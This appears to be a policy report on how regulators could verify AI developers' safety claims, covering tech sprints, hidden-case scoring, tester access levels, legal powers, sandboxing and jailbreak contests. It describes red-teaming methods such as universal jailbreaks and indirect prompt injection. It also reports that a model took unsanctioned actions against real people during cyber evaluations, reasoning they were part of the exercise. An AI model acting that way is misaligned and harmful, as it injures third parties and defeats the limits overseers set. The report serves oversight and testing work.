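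To avoid favouring anyone, the FCA advertises its sprints openly and seeks a mixture of large and small firms. It also limits how many people from one organisation can join a team, because a company might otherwise use the event to promote an existing product. The Alliance for Innovative Regulation sets stricter terms for its sprint on financial rules on 7 and 8 October 2026. Its *Reframing Financial Regulation Policy TechSprint Participant Agreement* says that people may apply only as individuals, not on behalf of an employer, and that the organisers choose the teams. This reduces a company's influence over a team, though participants may still favour their employers' interests.

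In the FCA's experience, teams work best with eight to ten members, 50 to 70 per cent of them doing hands-on technical work. It learned that this ratio matters at a 2018 sprint on pensions, which attracted many pension experts but too few programmers. Teams had to share programmers, and the FCA believes they attempted less as a result. Subject experts are usually busy at the start and end of a sprint and idle in between, so the FCA now prefers to let them move among the teams.

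A team working on safety claims would need programmers, someone who has tested AI models and a statistician. Consumer protection lawyers could move among the teams, along with investigators from the regulator who know what evidence would stand up in a case. The FCA's teams usually also include a "closer", a marketing expert who presents the team's work on the final day. This sprint could leave out that role, because a persuasive speaker makes it harder for judges to see how well the tool works.

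### Length and preparation

The FCA's early sprints lasted two weeks at most. It set their length according to the difficulty of the problem, the cost, the venue and how quickly people could build something with the available technology. In newer sprints, participants have worked online for two or three months. The longer format would suit safety claims better, because teams need time to build a tool, find out where it fails and improve it.

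The FCA spent a few months preparing its simpler events and about eight months preparing its large sprints on financial crime. For the large sprints, it booked the venue six months ahead and sent information packs to interested people three or four months ahead. Seven to ten working days before each one, it held a "bootcamp" where participants learned about the data, got access to the software and met possible teammates. Regulators new to the format can use the manual and workplan template in the Alliance for Innovative Regulation's *How to Produce a Regulatory TechSprint*.

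A sprint on safety claims would probably need at least eight months of preparation. Its organisers would have to write test cases, get experts to check the answers and set up a secure place for the teams to work.

### The 2023 greenwashing sprint

The Greenwashing TechSprint is the closest precedent because its teams built tools to check what companies claim about themselves. The Global Financial Innovation Network held it online, and the FCA chaired the network and hosted the final day. According to the FCA's *GFIN Greenwashing TechSprint*, growing demand for sustainable investments had increased the risk that financial firms would overstate their environmental credentials, deliberately or by accident.

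The sprint brought together 13 firms and 15 international regulators and other organisations. They worked for three months in the FCA's Digital Sandbox, an online service that gives developers data and tools to experiment with. Insig.AI supplied machine-readable company disclosures and tools for searching them. On 20 September 2023 the participants presented their work to a panel of independent judges.

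Participants chose between two problems. The first was how technology could help regulators verify that claims about financial products' environmental, social and governance (ESG) qualities were accurate and complete. The second was how technology could help people find and collect examples of greenwashing on firms' websites, on social media and in other documents, in a form that different countries could share.

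The judges gave four awards for each problem, as the FCA announced:

| Award | What it rewarded | Winner for verifying product claims | Winner for finding greenwashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | The most practical tool and the quickest to develop | GaiaLens (UK), for a benchmark that shows which ESG products may not match their claims | Neotas (UK), for software that analyses publicly available information about companies |
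| Eureka | The most original use of technology | Impact Scope (Estonia), for an AI tool that detects possible greenwashing in financial firms' products | King's College London, for software that compares companies' optional ESG disclosures with disclosures based on fundamentals |
| Jump | The most potential for a big advance | ICAG Partners (UK), for a standard method of assessing green finance programmes | FiData (UK), for software that finds and corrects exaggerated statements about green bonds and loans |
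| Globe Trotter | The most potential for use around the world | GaiaLens again | SKFH (Taiwan), for a website where investors can look up sustainability information |

None of the awards was for measured accuracy, which is odd because the sprint's first problem was how to verify that claims are accurate. The judges may have considered accuracy when they decided which tool was the most practical, but the FCA's announcement gives no error rate for any of the winners. Readers can't tell what share of misleading products the Impact Scope tool catches, or how many honest products it wrongly flags.

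A prize at this event is also weak evidence that a tool beat strong competition. Seven entrants won awards, which is more than half if the 13 firms were the only competitors.

Other financial sprints have used similar criteria. The FCA's 2019 sprint had a judging criterion called "effectiveness", but it covered a tool's "potential" to improve detection rates and how many organisations could adopt it. India's securities regulator, SEBI, attracted 525 teams to a sprint in 2026. According to Outlook Business' *Kellton Wins First Prize At SEBI Securities Market TechSprint 2026* (2026), a press release from the winning company, the judges considered market impact, technology and innovation, feasibility, scalability and alignment with SEBI's aims.

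These criteria make sense when the organisers mainly want to interest banks and investors in early ideas. But mistakes by a tool for checking safety claims could lead a regulator to accuse an honest company or clear a dishonest one.

### The FTC's Voice Cloning Challenge

The FTC's Voice Cloning Challenge shows how a regulator can run a more formal competition. Entrants worked separately and sent in their proposals, so it was not a tech sprint. The FTC wanted ways to protect people from software that imitates a particular person's voice. Fraudsters use this software to pose as a relative in trouble over the phone. The FTC ran the challenge under section 105 of the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010, which lets federal agencies offer prizes to encourage innovation.

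The FTC announced its voice-cloning challenge on 16 November 2023 and accepted entries from 2 to 12 January 2024. Entrants could propose a way to keep unauthorised people from using voice-cloning software, detect a cloned voice during a call, or check a recording afterwards. Popular Science's *The FTC wants your help fighting AI vocal cloning scams* lists a first prize of $25,000, a second prize of $4,000 and up to three prizes of $2,000. Organisations with ten or more employees could compete only for a separate award with no prize money.

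Under the FTC's official rules, each entry consisted of a one-page summary, an explanation of up to ten pages and an optional video of up to five minutes. A panel chosen by the FTC picked up to 20 finalists from the summaries and videos alone. Expert judges then read the full explanations. The criteria included who would have to implement the idea and, as TransNexus' *FTC Voice Cloning Challenge and prizes* notes, how well it might work in practice and how feasible it would be to carry out.

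The rules did not require a working tool. Entrants could include their source code, but could not require judges to create an account, pay for anything or spend an unreasonable amount of time on the entry. Judges were therefore comparing descriptions, so an excellent detector with a dull summary could have lost its place in the final to a poor detector with a better summary.

The FTC named four winners, including a system that checks phone calls in two-second pieces and flags those that may be fake. The FTC concluded that no single method would solve the problem. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that the winners would share $35,000, a modest amount for a federal agency to spend on surveying possible approaches. A similar contest could help a regulator collect ideas before a sprint on safety claims, but the regulator would still have to test the tools.

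### Scoring tools on hidden cases

A sprint on safety claims should score tools on cases whose answers only the organisers know. Each case would pair a claim with the evidence offered for it, and the tool would have to determine whether the evidence supports the claim.

The organisers could write these cases in pairs. In one version, the evidence supports the claim. In the other, they plant a fault. The developer might have tested an older model, for example, or measured refusals only in English but claimed the same rate for every language. With pairs, a tool can't score well just by learning that unsupported claims tend to be longer or contain more percentages.

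Two experts should check every answer independently, and the organisers should discard the cases on which the experts disagree. This removes some of the hardest cases, so the tools will look a little better than they are. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones. Real cases such as Workado's would help, but the language models inside many of the tools may have been trained on text about them.

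At the start of the sprint, teams would receive practice cases with the answers. At the end, they would hand over their finished tools, and the organisers would run each one once on the hidden cases. If teams could submit several versions and see a score each time, they would gradually adapt their tools to the hidden cases.

Suppose that there are 100 hidden cases, with 40 unsupported claims and 60 sound ones, and that two tools perform as follows:

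| Result | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims caught, out of 40 | 36 | 28 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged, out of 60 | 18 | 3 |
| Correct answers, out of 100 | 78 | 85 |

Tool B gives more correct answers, but that is a poor measure by itself, since a tool that never flagged anything would get 60 out of 100 right. The regulator also needs to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. If it considers a missed claim five times as bad as a false positive, Tool A does better, with 4 × 5 + 18 = 38 penalty points to Tool B's 12 × 5 + 3 = 63.

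However, 40 per cent of the hidden cases were unsupported claims, and the proportion among real claims could be much lower. Suppose the regulator uses both tools on 400 published claims, of which 40 are unsupported, and each tool makes mistakes at the same rates as before. Tool A misses 4 unsupported claims and wrongly flags 108 sound ones, for a total of 128 points. Tool B misses 12 and wrongly flags 18, for a total of 78, so Tool B is now the better choice. A quarter of Tool A's 144 flags are correct, compared with 61 per cent of Tool B's 46.

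The average penalty per claim is

5*pm* + (1 − *p*)*f*

where *p* is the proportion of claims that are unsupported, *m* is the share of those that the tool misses, and *f* is the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags. For these two tools, the penalties are equal when *p* is 20 per cent. Tool A is better above that point and Tool B is better below it. A regulator should therefore estimate *p* and choose the weight before the sprint, then use both to calculate the scores. If it can't make a sensible estimate, it can publish both error rates and leave out the overall ranking.

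A hundred cases are also too few to separate tools that perform similarly. Tool B wrongly flagged 3 of the 60 sound claims, or 5 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 14 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). At 14 per cent, it would wrongly flag about 50 of the 360 sound claims in the example instead of 18. The organisers should write several hundred cases if they can, and declare a tie when the difference between two tools could easily be due to chance.

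Human judges could still assess whether a tool explains each flag clearly enough for an official to check it, how much it costs to run, and whether regulators in other countries could use it. These qualities should count only for tools that meet a minimum standard on the hidden cases. The FCA invites between 8 and 15 outside judges so that nobody mistakes the winner for the regulator's own choice. The same arrangement would work here.

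### Who owns the tools

At most of its sprints, the FCA has told participants that everything a team creates belongs equally to all its members, who are responsible for protecting it. For the 2019 sprint, it also supplied a non-disclosure agreement that teammates could sign with one another. Leaving ownership to the teams keeps the FCA out of disputes but gives it no clear right to use the results. A regulator that later wanted to use a tool might need permission from ten people at ten organisations.

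Entrants in the Voice Cloning Challenge also kept their intellectual property, but they gave the FTC a permanent, free and worldwide licence to use their submissions. A sprint on safety claims should have a similar rule that explicitly covers source code and the right to modify it. The regulator would also need permission to show a developer how the tool reached its result, because a company facing an accusation will want to examine the method.

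The Alliance for Innovative Regulation has the most open terms, under which anyone may use and adapt what participants create. Openness lets outside experts find mistakes in a tool, but it would also let developers run the tool on their own system cards and reword the cards until the flags disappeared, perhaps without gathering more evidence. One compromise would be to publish the code but not the hidden cases.

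### Conflicts of interest and publicity

Sprints have often relied on donations. Outside organisations hosted the FCA's first six sprints. They generally covered the venue, catering and internet access, and lent the equivalent of one or two full-time staff for the final month. Large cloud companies provided computing for free. In a sprint on AI safety claims, the same arrangement would make some AI developers sponsors, because companies such as Google and Microsoft both sell cloud computing and build AI models.

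The regulator should pay for the event itself or raise the money from organisations with no stake in the outcome, because a sponsor can benefit without interfering. SoFi, an American financial company, supported the October 2026 sprint on modernising financial regulation, in which it has an obvious interest. Nothing suggests that SoFi influenced the teams, but readers of their proposals may reasonably wonder whether it did. If AI developers paid for a sprint on their own claims, people would have similar doubts about any lenient tool it produced.

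Developers may still have to supply some of the data, because only they have the full records of their tests. The regulator can ask for a complete list of tests and select from it at random, so that it doesn't see only the ones that went well. It should also write the hidden cases itself, without showing them to any developer.

Whether developers' staff should compete is harder to decide. They know more than most people about how to test a model, but they could steer a team away from weaknesses in their employer's claims or learn exactly what the regulator's new tool misses. One solution would be to keep them out of the teams and the judging but have them answer questions from every team, with a written record that everyone can see.

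The FTC's Voice Cloning Challenge offers a model for choosing judges. The agency barred anyone with a family, business or financial relationship with a judge or with its own staff from entering. Judges could withdraw from particular entries, and entrants had to omit their names and employers from submissions, though they could appear in their own videos. Such strict rules may be hard to apply to AI safety because many of the experts have worked with developers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes potential conflicts of interest among outside evaluators and a "lopsided power dynamic" between them and the companies they assess. At the least, judges should disclose any work for or funding from developers and stay out of decisions that affect those companies.

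Publicity can also cause problems after the event. The FCA tells participants how they may describe their involvement, and its agreements with hosts can require its approval for every press release. It posts all the teams' work on its website but endorses none of it. Winners still have an incentive to advertise. Kellton, which won SEBI's sprint, announced that its victory "strongly validates" its ability to build responsible AI for highly regulated industries. An AI developer might present its participation in a sprint as proof that its model is safe, so the sprint's terms should forbid this.

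The companies whose claims the teams examine also need some protection. If a team publicly demonstrated its prototype on a real company's system card, a false positive could damage that company before anyone had checked the result. Teams should use invented companies at the public showcase and report any doubts about real ones privately to the regulator.

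## Getting access to models and internal evidence

Sprint teams can build most of a checking tool with invented system cards and logs, but the regulator eventually has to use it on a real model or company records. Although anyone can read a system card, the regulator needs the developer's agreement or a legal power to test an unreleased model or read the minutes of a safety meeting. No regulator seems to have obtained such access for a sprint, so the precedents come from testing institutes, proposals for independent auditing, and the law.

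### Levels of access

A team that has only public documents can compare a developer's statements with one another and with the results the developer chose to publish. Black-box access lets the team send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access lets the team examine the model's internals. These include the weights (the numbers that store what the model learned in training), the activations (the values it computes while handling a particular input) and the gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output).

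Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access. Testers might be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. They might also see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word or part of a word.

Those probabilities can save a lot of testing. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain request once in 1,000 tries. A tester who sees only the replies needs nearly 3,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that answer even once. A tester with the probabilities can write out one dangerous reply and multiply the chances of its successive words to get the chance of that exact reply, without waiting for the model to produce it. This is only a minimum for the overall risk, because the model could word a dangerous answer in many other ways.

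*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a developer can give outside testers: access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three Access Levels, each of which includes everything in the previous one.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
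| AL1 | Black-box access, including versions without trained refusals, filters that testers can switch off, and the model's written reasoning | The instructions built into the product, a summary of the company's own tests, and how well its filters perform | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, including fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' response to each input | How the company ran its tests, and the product's detailed settings | At least 20 working days |
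| AL3 | White-box access | Full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data, and rules on which employees can use the model | More than 20 working days |

Charnock and colleagues designed these levels to fit the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code calls for "appropriate" access without saying exactly what that means. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum, but developers have often given less. For example, outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence for AL3 comes from models whose weights anyone can download. Because they relied on public information, they may have missed more generous private arrangements.

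Twenty working days is longer than any of the FCA's early sprints. A three-month sprint would leave enough time, but a developer may change an unreleased model considerably in that time. The regulator should ask the developer to keep one version available throughout the sprint and to list any differences between it and the version it releases.

Brundage and colleagues use a different scale, with four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence people can place in an audit of a whole company. AAL-1 is the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them and draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think that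 neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

Access Levels are more useful for planning tests of a model, and Assurance Levels for deciding how much to trust a finding about a company's conduct. A team could have AL3 access to a model's internals and still not know whether managers skipped a safety review.

### The access each claim needs

Refuting a claim usually takes less access than supporting it. If a model completes a task that its developer said it could not do, the claim is false, however the testers got access. Testers need to know much more about the conditions before they can conclude anything from a failure.

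| Claim | Enough to refute it | Needed to support it | What a team loses with less |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model will not do something | Black-box access to the public product | The same access, with one fixed version and permission to send thousands of forbidden requests | It can only check whether the developer's published figures are consistent |
| The model cannot do something | Black-box access to any version that the claim covers | A version without refusals or filters, suitable tools, at least 20 working days and preferably fine-tuning | It cannot tell inability from refusal or poor elicitation |
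| A safeguard stops a stated share of attacks | Black-box access and the developer's definition of an attack | A way to switch the safeguard off, its response to each input, and the developer's test records | It cannot tell which safeguard stopped an attack or reproduce the percentage |
| The company follows a stated practice | One reliable record of a breach | Complete records and interviews with staff | It can only look for contradictions in public statements |

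When testers use only the public product, refusals make it harder to check a claim that a model cannot do something. Charnock and colleagues point out that limits on the number of queries may also prevent testers from collecting enough results. With deeper access, testers can read the model's written reasoning, which helps them tell refusals from real failures, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary instructions miss.

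Internal test records matter for claims about models too. A company might report only the results it got with safeguards on, which would understate how dangerous the model would be if someone defeated them. The regulator should ask for results with safeguards on and off. A less demanding option is an attestation, in which the company confirms a fact without handing over the evidence. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that OpenAI's internal results did not contradict METR's findings. This was better than no assurance, but METR had to trust OpenAI's statement.

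Checking claims about internal practice often requires interviews because accurate records can still mislead. Minutes might show that a safety committee met on the right date but not that its members received the test results only ten minutes beforehand. Investigators could separately interview the people who ran the tests and the people who approved the release, then compare their accounts with the dated files. Sprint teams should not take part in these interviews, though investigators could use the teams' software to generate questions.

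### Voluntary agreements with testing institutes

The US institute that later became CAISI made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. NIST said the agreements were for collaborative research on evaluating models and reducing risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Neither this institute nor AISI set out to catch developers making false claims.

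This friendly arrangement can give testers very good access. Anthropic says it gave government testers direct access to the scores its filters assigned, which helped them refine their attacks, and kept in daily contact with them during critical phases. It concluded that long collaborations uncover more complex weaknesses than single evaluations. Anthropic has an interest in presenting the partnership favourably, but a regulator that sent formal demands for each item would struggle to get the same quick, informal help.

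Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and that of its American counterpart at $10 million. According to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every advanced model from the major Western companies. Within weeks, Britain had lost access to one of the most important of these models.

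### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and restricted it to approved partners because the model had relaxed safeguards. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to the UK's AISI, though the company had given similar American organisations access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

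The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a September letter in which AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given AISI no explanation for this.

On 25 September, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) described a broader restriction, in which the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents this request as the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. That would fit AISI's letter, but neither Anthropic nor the US government appears to have confirmed it.

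Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not list the others, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* attributes the change to work by British ministers with the US government and the companies. Narayan was confident the tests would continue but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported.

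The agreement did not give AISI a right of access. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in November that AISI still had no legal power to make companies share models and relied on their goodwill. In this case, access apparently also depended on the White House's goodwill.

Access to models can end suddenly, as it did after an earlier American order. On 12 June 2026, the Department of Commerce told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including access by its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office. Negotiations over restoring them took 18 days. In *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes,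 South Korean official says*, Yoo (2026) reported that delegates from national institutes meeting in Seoul wanted the US government to give them information earlier, before any similar action.

An international sprint that depended on one of these models could have lost access to it halfway through. Organisers should have a substitute ready, preferably an open-weight model, which they can download and run on their own computers. The substitute would let teams finish their tools, but tests on it would provide no evidence about the developer's claim.

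### Legal powers to demand access

In July 2026, before the dispute over Mythos 5.1, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, called for a dedicated UK regulator. The regulator would be able to compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the argument that AISI has excellent technical staff but depends on companies' cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action, so it can discover a risk without being able to prevent it.

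The Mythos 5.1 case supports the institute's point about cooperation but shows how little a British power to compel access might achieve alone. Parliament can require an American company to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but that gives the company no reason to submit a model it isn't offering there. The company also could not easily obey a British demand that conflicted with an American order. Compulsion might also lead a company that now answers testers' questions every day to start sending every reply through its lawyers.

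Some British politicians also want to change the law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended in September that AISI be given a statutory basis. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed gaps including the lack of statutory powers over model access and the lack of independent verification of safety claims.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act already lets the European Commission demand the documents and other information it needs to check whether the provider of a general-purpose model complies with the Act. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers associated with the most capable models. The Commission may request access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use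 another, or by other technical means, including access to source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, and it made requests for information that month. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. The powers exist to check compliance with the Act, so the Commission could not use them merely because it doubted an advertisement.

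Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and those experts could use software from an earlier sprint. The Commission could not simply appoint the sprint teams, since some of their members might work for the developer or its rivals.

Governments can also set conditions as customers. In May 2026, the Miami Herald reported on a proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation to deny government contracts to companies whose most advanced models fail a security review. Brundage and colleagues likewise want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems. Such conditions would need no general power over developers, but would have little effect on a company that could do without the contract.

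### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. They would check whether developers were keeping their safety commitments, according to a commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to this step and that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

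Embedded evaluators could be especially useful for testing claims about internal practice. They could see models that the company uses but never releases, watch how staff handle a bad test result, and notice when a review happens after the decision it was meant to inform. They could also run a regulator's tool on real records without taking them out of the building.

A developer that offers access can set the terms. The regulator should ask who chooses, pays and can dismiss the evaluators, which meetings they can attend and files they can read without asking, and whether they can report a problem outside the company before management approves the wording. An evaluator who has worked beside the same engineers for a year may also find it harder to accuse them of misleading the public. Brundage and colleagues propose protections that would help, including public disclosure of financial ties,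 standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry.

Embedding an evaluator in a company is still a voluntary arrangement if the evaluator has no duty to report to the regulator. The regulator may then learn only what the company would have told it anyway. The evaluator and the regulator could sign an agreement that defines which findings the evaluator must pass on.

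### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving outsiders deeper access. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone who sees word probabilities may be able to work out parts of a model's design, and that white-box access could in extreme cases help someone reconstruct the model's weights. A record of successful attacks on a filter would be useful to criminals. A malicious tester could use a version of the model that does not refuse requests to plan a real cyberattack.

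Less dramatic leaks may be more likely. For example, evaluators who work for several companies could carry one company's methods to another without copying any files. Supervising visitors also takes time from engineers and security staff, and a long evaluation can delay a release.

The authors think that existing technical and legal protections can deal with most of these risks, and that developers could achieve AL2 today. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from a British defence and security think tank, similarly recommends that security concerns should not impede safety-critical tests. Both arguments concern professional evaluators. A sprint might bring together eighty people from forty organisations, some of them competitors, and a developer could reasonably refuse to give them all grey-box access.

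### Keeping secrets out of the sprint

The simplest way to protect confidential material is to separate building a tool from using it. Sprint teams build the tool using only public or invented material. After the event, a few people from the regulator or a testing institute run it on the confidential material, which the teams never see and so can't leak.

A sprint that uses synthetic records works only if they resemble the real ones. Real logs have missing dates, abbreviations and several names for the same model, and software that performs perfectly on tidy examples may fail on them. The regulator could ask developers for blank forms, lists of their database fields and descriptions of common errors, which they could provide without revealing test results. It could then put the same kinds of inconsistencies and gaps into the synthetic records.

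If a tool has to query a confidential model, the developer can keep the model on its own computers. The testers send a program or a set of requests, and the developer's system runs it and returns the agreed results. Charnock and colleagues call this structured access. It can support some grey-box and white-box methods without giving anyone a copy of the weights.

When the developer controls the computer that produces the evidence, it could run the wrong version by mistake, or recognise the test and prepare for it. The regulator should send the test requests as late as possible, ask the developer to state the exact version and settings in writing, and keep a complete log. For claims about the public product, the regulator can also send some of the same requests through an ordinary customer account and compare the results.

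A secure enclave could offer stronger protection. It is a sealed part of a computer that can process data without letting the computer's operator read them, so it could hide the testers' requests from the developer and the model from the testers. But enclaves are still inefficient for very large computations, and Charnock and colleagues note that all the parties have to be online at once. Cryptographic proofs that a reported result came from a particular model may eventually help too.

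When documents are too sensitive to send out, investigators can read them in a secure room at the developer's office, on computers without wireless connections. Their accounts should give access only to the files they need and expire when the visit ends, and the system should record what they view. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also propose using AI to summarise documents that nobody outside the developer may read. That would be risky for checking a safety claim, because the summary might omit a sentence that contradicts it. An investigator should at least be able to compare some of the summaries with the originals.

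The regulator needs to vet everyone who enters the room or uses a restricted model, checking their identity, employer, financial interests and experience with dangerous material. It should exclude staff of competing developers and check whether export rules limit access by nationality, as the June order did. It could also divide the work, with one person reading the filter's test records and another examining its settings, so that neither leaves with everything an attacker would need.

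Non-disclosure agreements should protect trade secrets without preventing testers from reporting danger. According to Mint, strict agreements bind AISI's staff, some of whom express concern about new systems only in private. A sprint's agreement should explicitly allow participants to tell the regulator about any suspected lawbreaking or serious risk, even if the developer objects.

### Legal protection for testers

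Testing a safeguard often means breaking the developer's terms of use. A tester who sends thousands of requests for malicious software may lose their account, and one who bypasses a security control may face a lawsuit or a criminal investigation. These risks will probably discourage university researchers and small firms more than large companies with their own lawyers.

Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors", rules that protect people who test AI systems in good faith. Testers would be protected only if they followed established good practice, and injured people should still have someone to hold responsible.

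A sprint could give testers limited protection by contract. Before testing begins, the developer would agree in writing not to suspend the testers' named accounts or sue them over tests within the agreed scope. The agreement would specify the models, dates and permitted methods, along with what testers must do if they find personal data or a dangerous weakness. They might have to stop testing, tell the developer and the regulator the same day, and wait before publishing details. The waiting period needs an end date, because otherwise the developer could keep an embarrassing result secret indefinitely.

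Neither the regulator nor the developer can give permission on behalf of third parties. If a test reaches a third party's computer, the contract will not protect the tester from that party's legal claims, and the regulator usually cannot promise that prosecutors will not act. Wider protection would require legislation.

### Isolating the test environment

AISI's own tests in July 2026 show that this is a practical risk. The institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs of its cyber evaluations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task.

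Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 per cent. A sprint team that carried out 50 independent runs with the same risk would have about a 99 per cent chance of at least one such action. Most sprint tools would be far less dangerous, since software that compares a system card with a list of tests doesn't need to let a model act on other computers. But a team that tests claims about hacking ability should prepare for this behaviour.

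The researchers later recreated the evaluation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. An instruction to stay within the exercise is therefore not enough protection.

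The test environment has to prevent contact with the outside world. Organisers should fill it with invented people and companies, keep real passwords out, and block outside connections by default. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the environment needs one connection to them, which should carry only the model's inputs and outputs. Specialists who did not build the environment should try to find ways out before the sprint begins. During the runs, someone needs the authority to stop everything immediately, and organisers should keep the logs on a separate system that the model cannot alter.

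When a model attempts something outside the task, the team should report it even if the environment blocks the attempt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. If the developer claims that its model stays within the limits users set, the blocked attempt may be the most relevant result of the test.

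## Testing a model's behaviour through open contests

A regulator can use an open contest to test some claims about a public product without seeing the developer's records. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, such contests are useful because participants adapt their attacks, as real attackers do.

Singapore, Britain and the United States have helped to run contests that test models' behaviour, but no government appears to have held one to check a particular developer's safety claim. A regulator could borrow much of the design of these contests.

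### How to build a contest

Organisers have to decide at the start whether they are looking for safeguard failures or hidden ability. To find safeguard failures, they leave the safeguards on and ask entrants to make the model do something it should refuse. If they are looking for hidden ability, they ask entrants to get the best performance they can from the model on a hard task, preferably with the safeguards off.

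They then choose the exact system that entrants will attack. Gray Swan, an American security company, has run several large contests on an online platform called the Arena. It also helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, so some of the companies whose models are attacked are its customers. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the public Arena offers only models with safeguards. In private contests, vetted entrants who have signed non-disclosure agreements sometimes attack models without safeguards.

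Even a model tested with safeguards may differ from the product on sale. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a contest in late 2025, Gray Swan asked developers to switch off the extra filters that some of them normally add. Gray Swan also switched off the reasoning that most of the models can write out before they answer. This made the models easier to compare, but a regulator testing a claim about a filter would have to leave it on.

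A contest also needs rules on what entrants may do. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) regulates and promotes the country's digital industries. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes a January 2026 contest that limited the use of AI tools and banned brute-force attacks, attempts to overload the system, and collaboration between entrants. Gray Swan requires a person to direct each AI agent (a system that can take actions, such as sending emails or running code) and bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

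OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) defines a valid failure with unusual precision. Entrants look for a "universal jailbreak", a single prompt that gets the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions. The prompt has to work from a new chat, without triggering the company's moderation.

An exact definition makes entries easier to grade, but this one would be wrong for some claims. If a developer said that its model never helps with biological weapons, one dangerous answer would refute the claim, yet an entrant who got four answers would not qualify for the main prize. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, made a similar objection to an earlier Anthropic contest with ten questions, because he thought that a jailbreak that worked on only some of them would still have revealed a worrying gap. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) partly addressed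 this objection. It offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer all ten of its questions and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers with several prompts.

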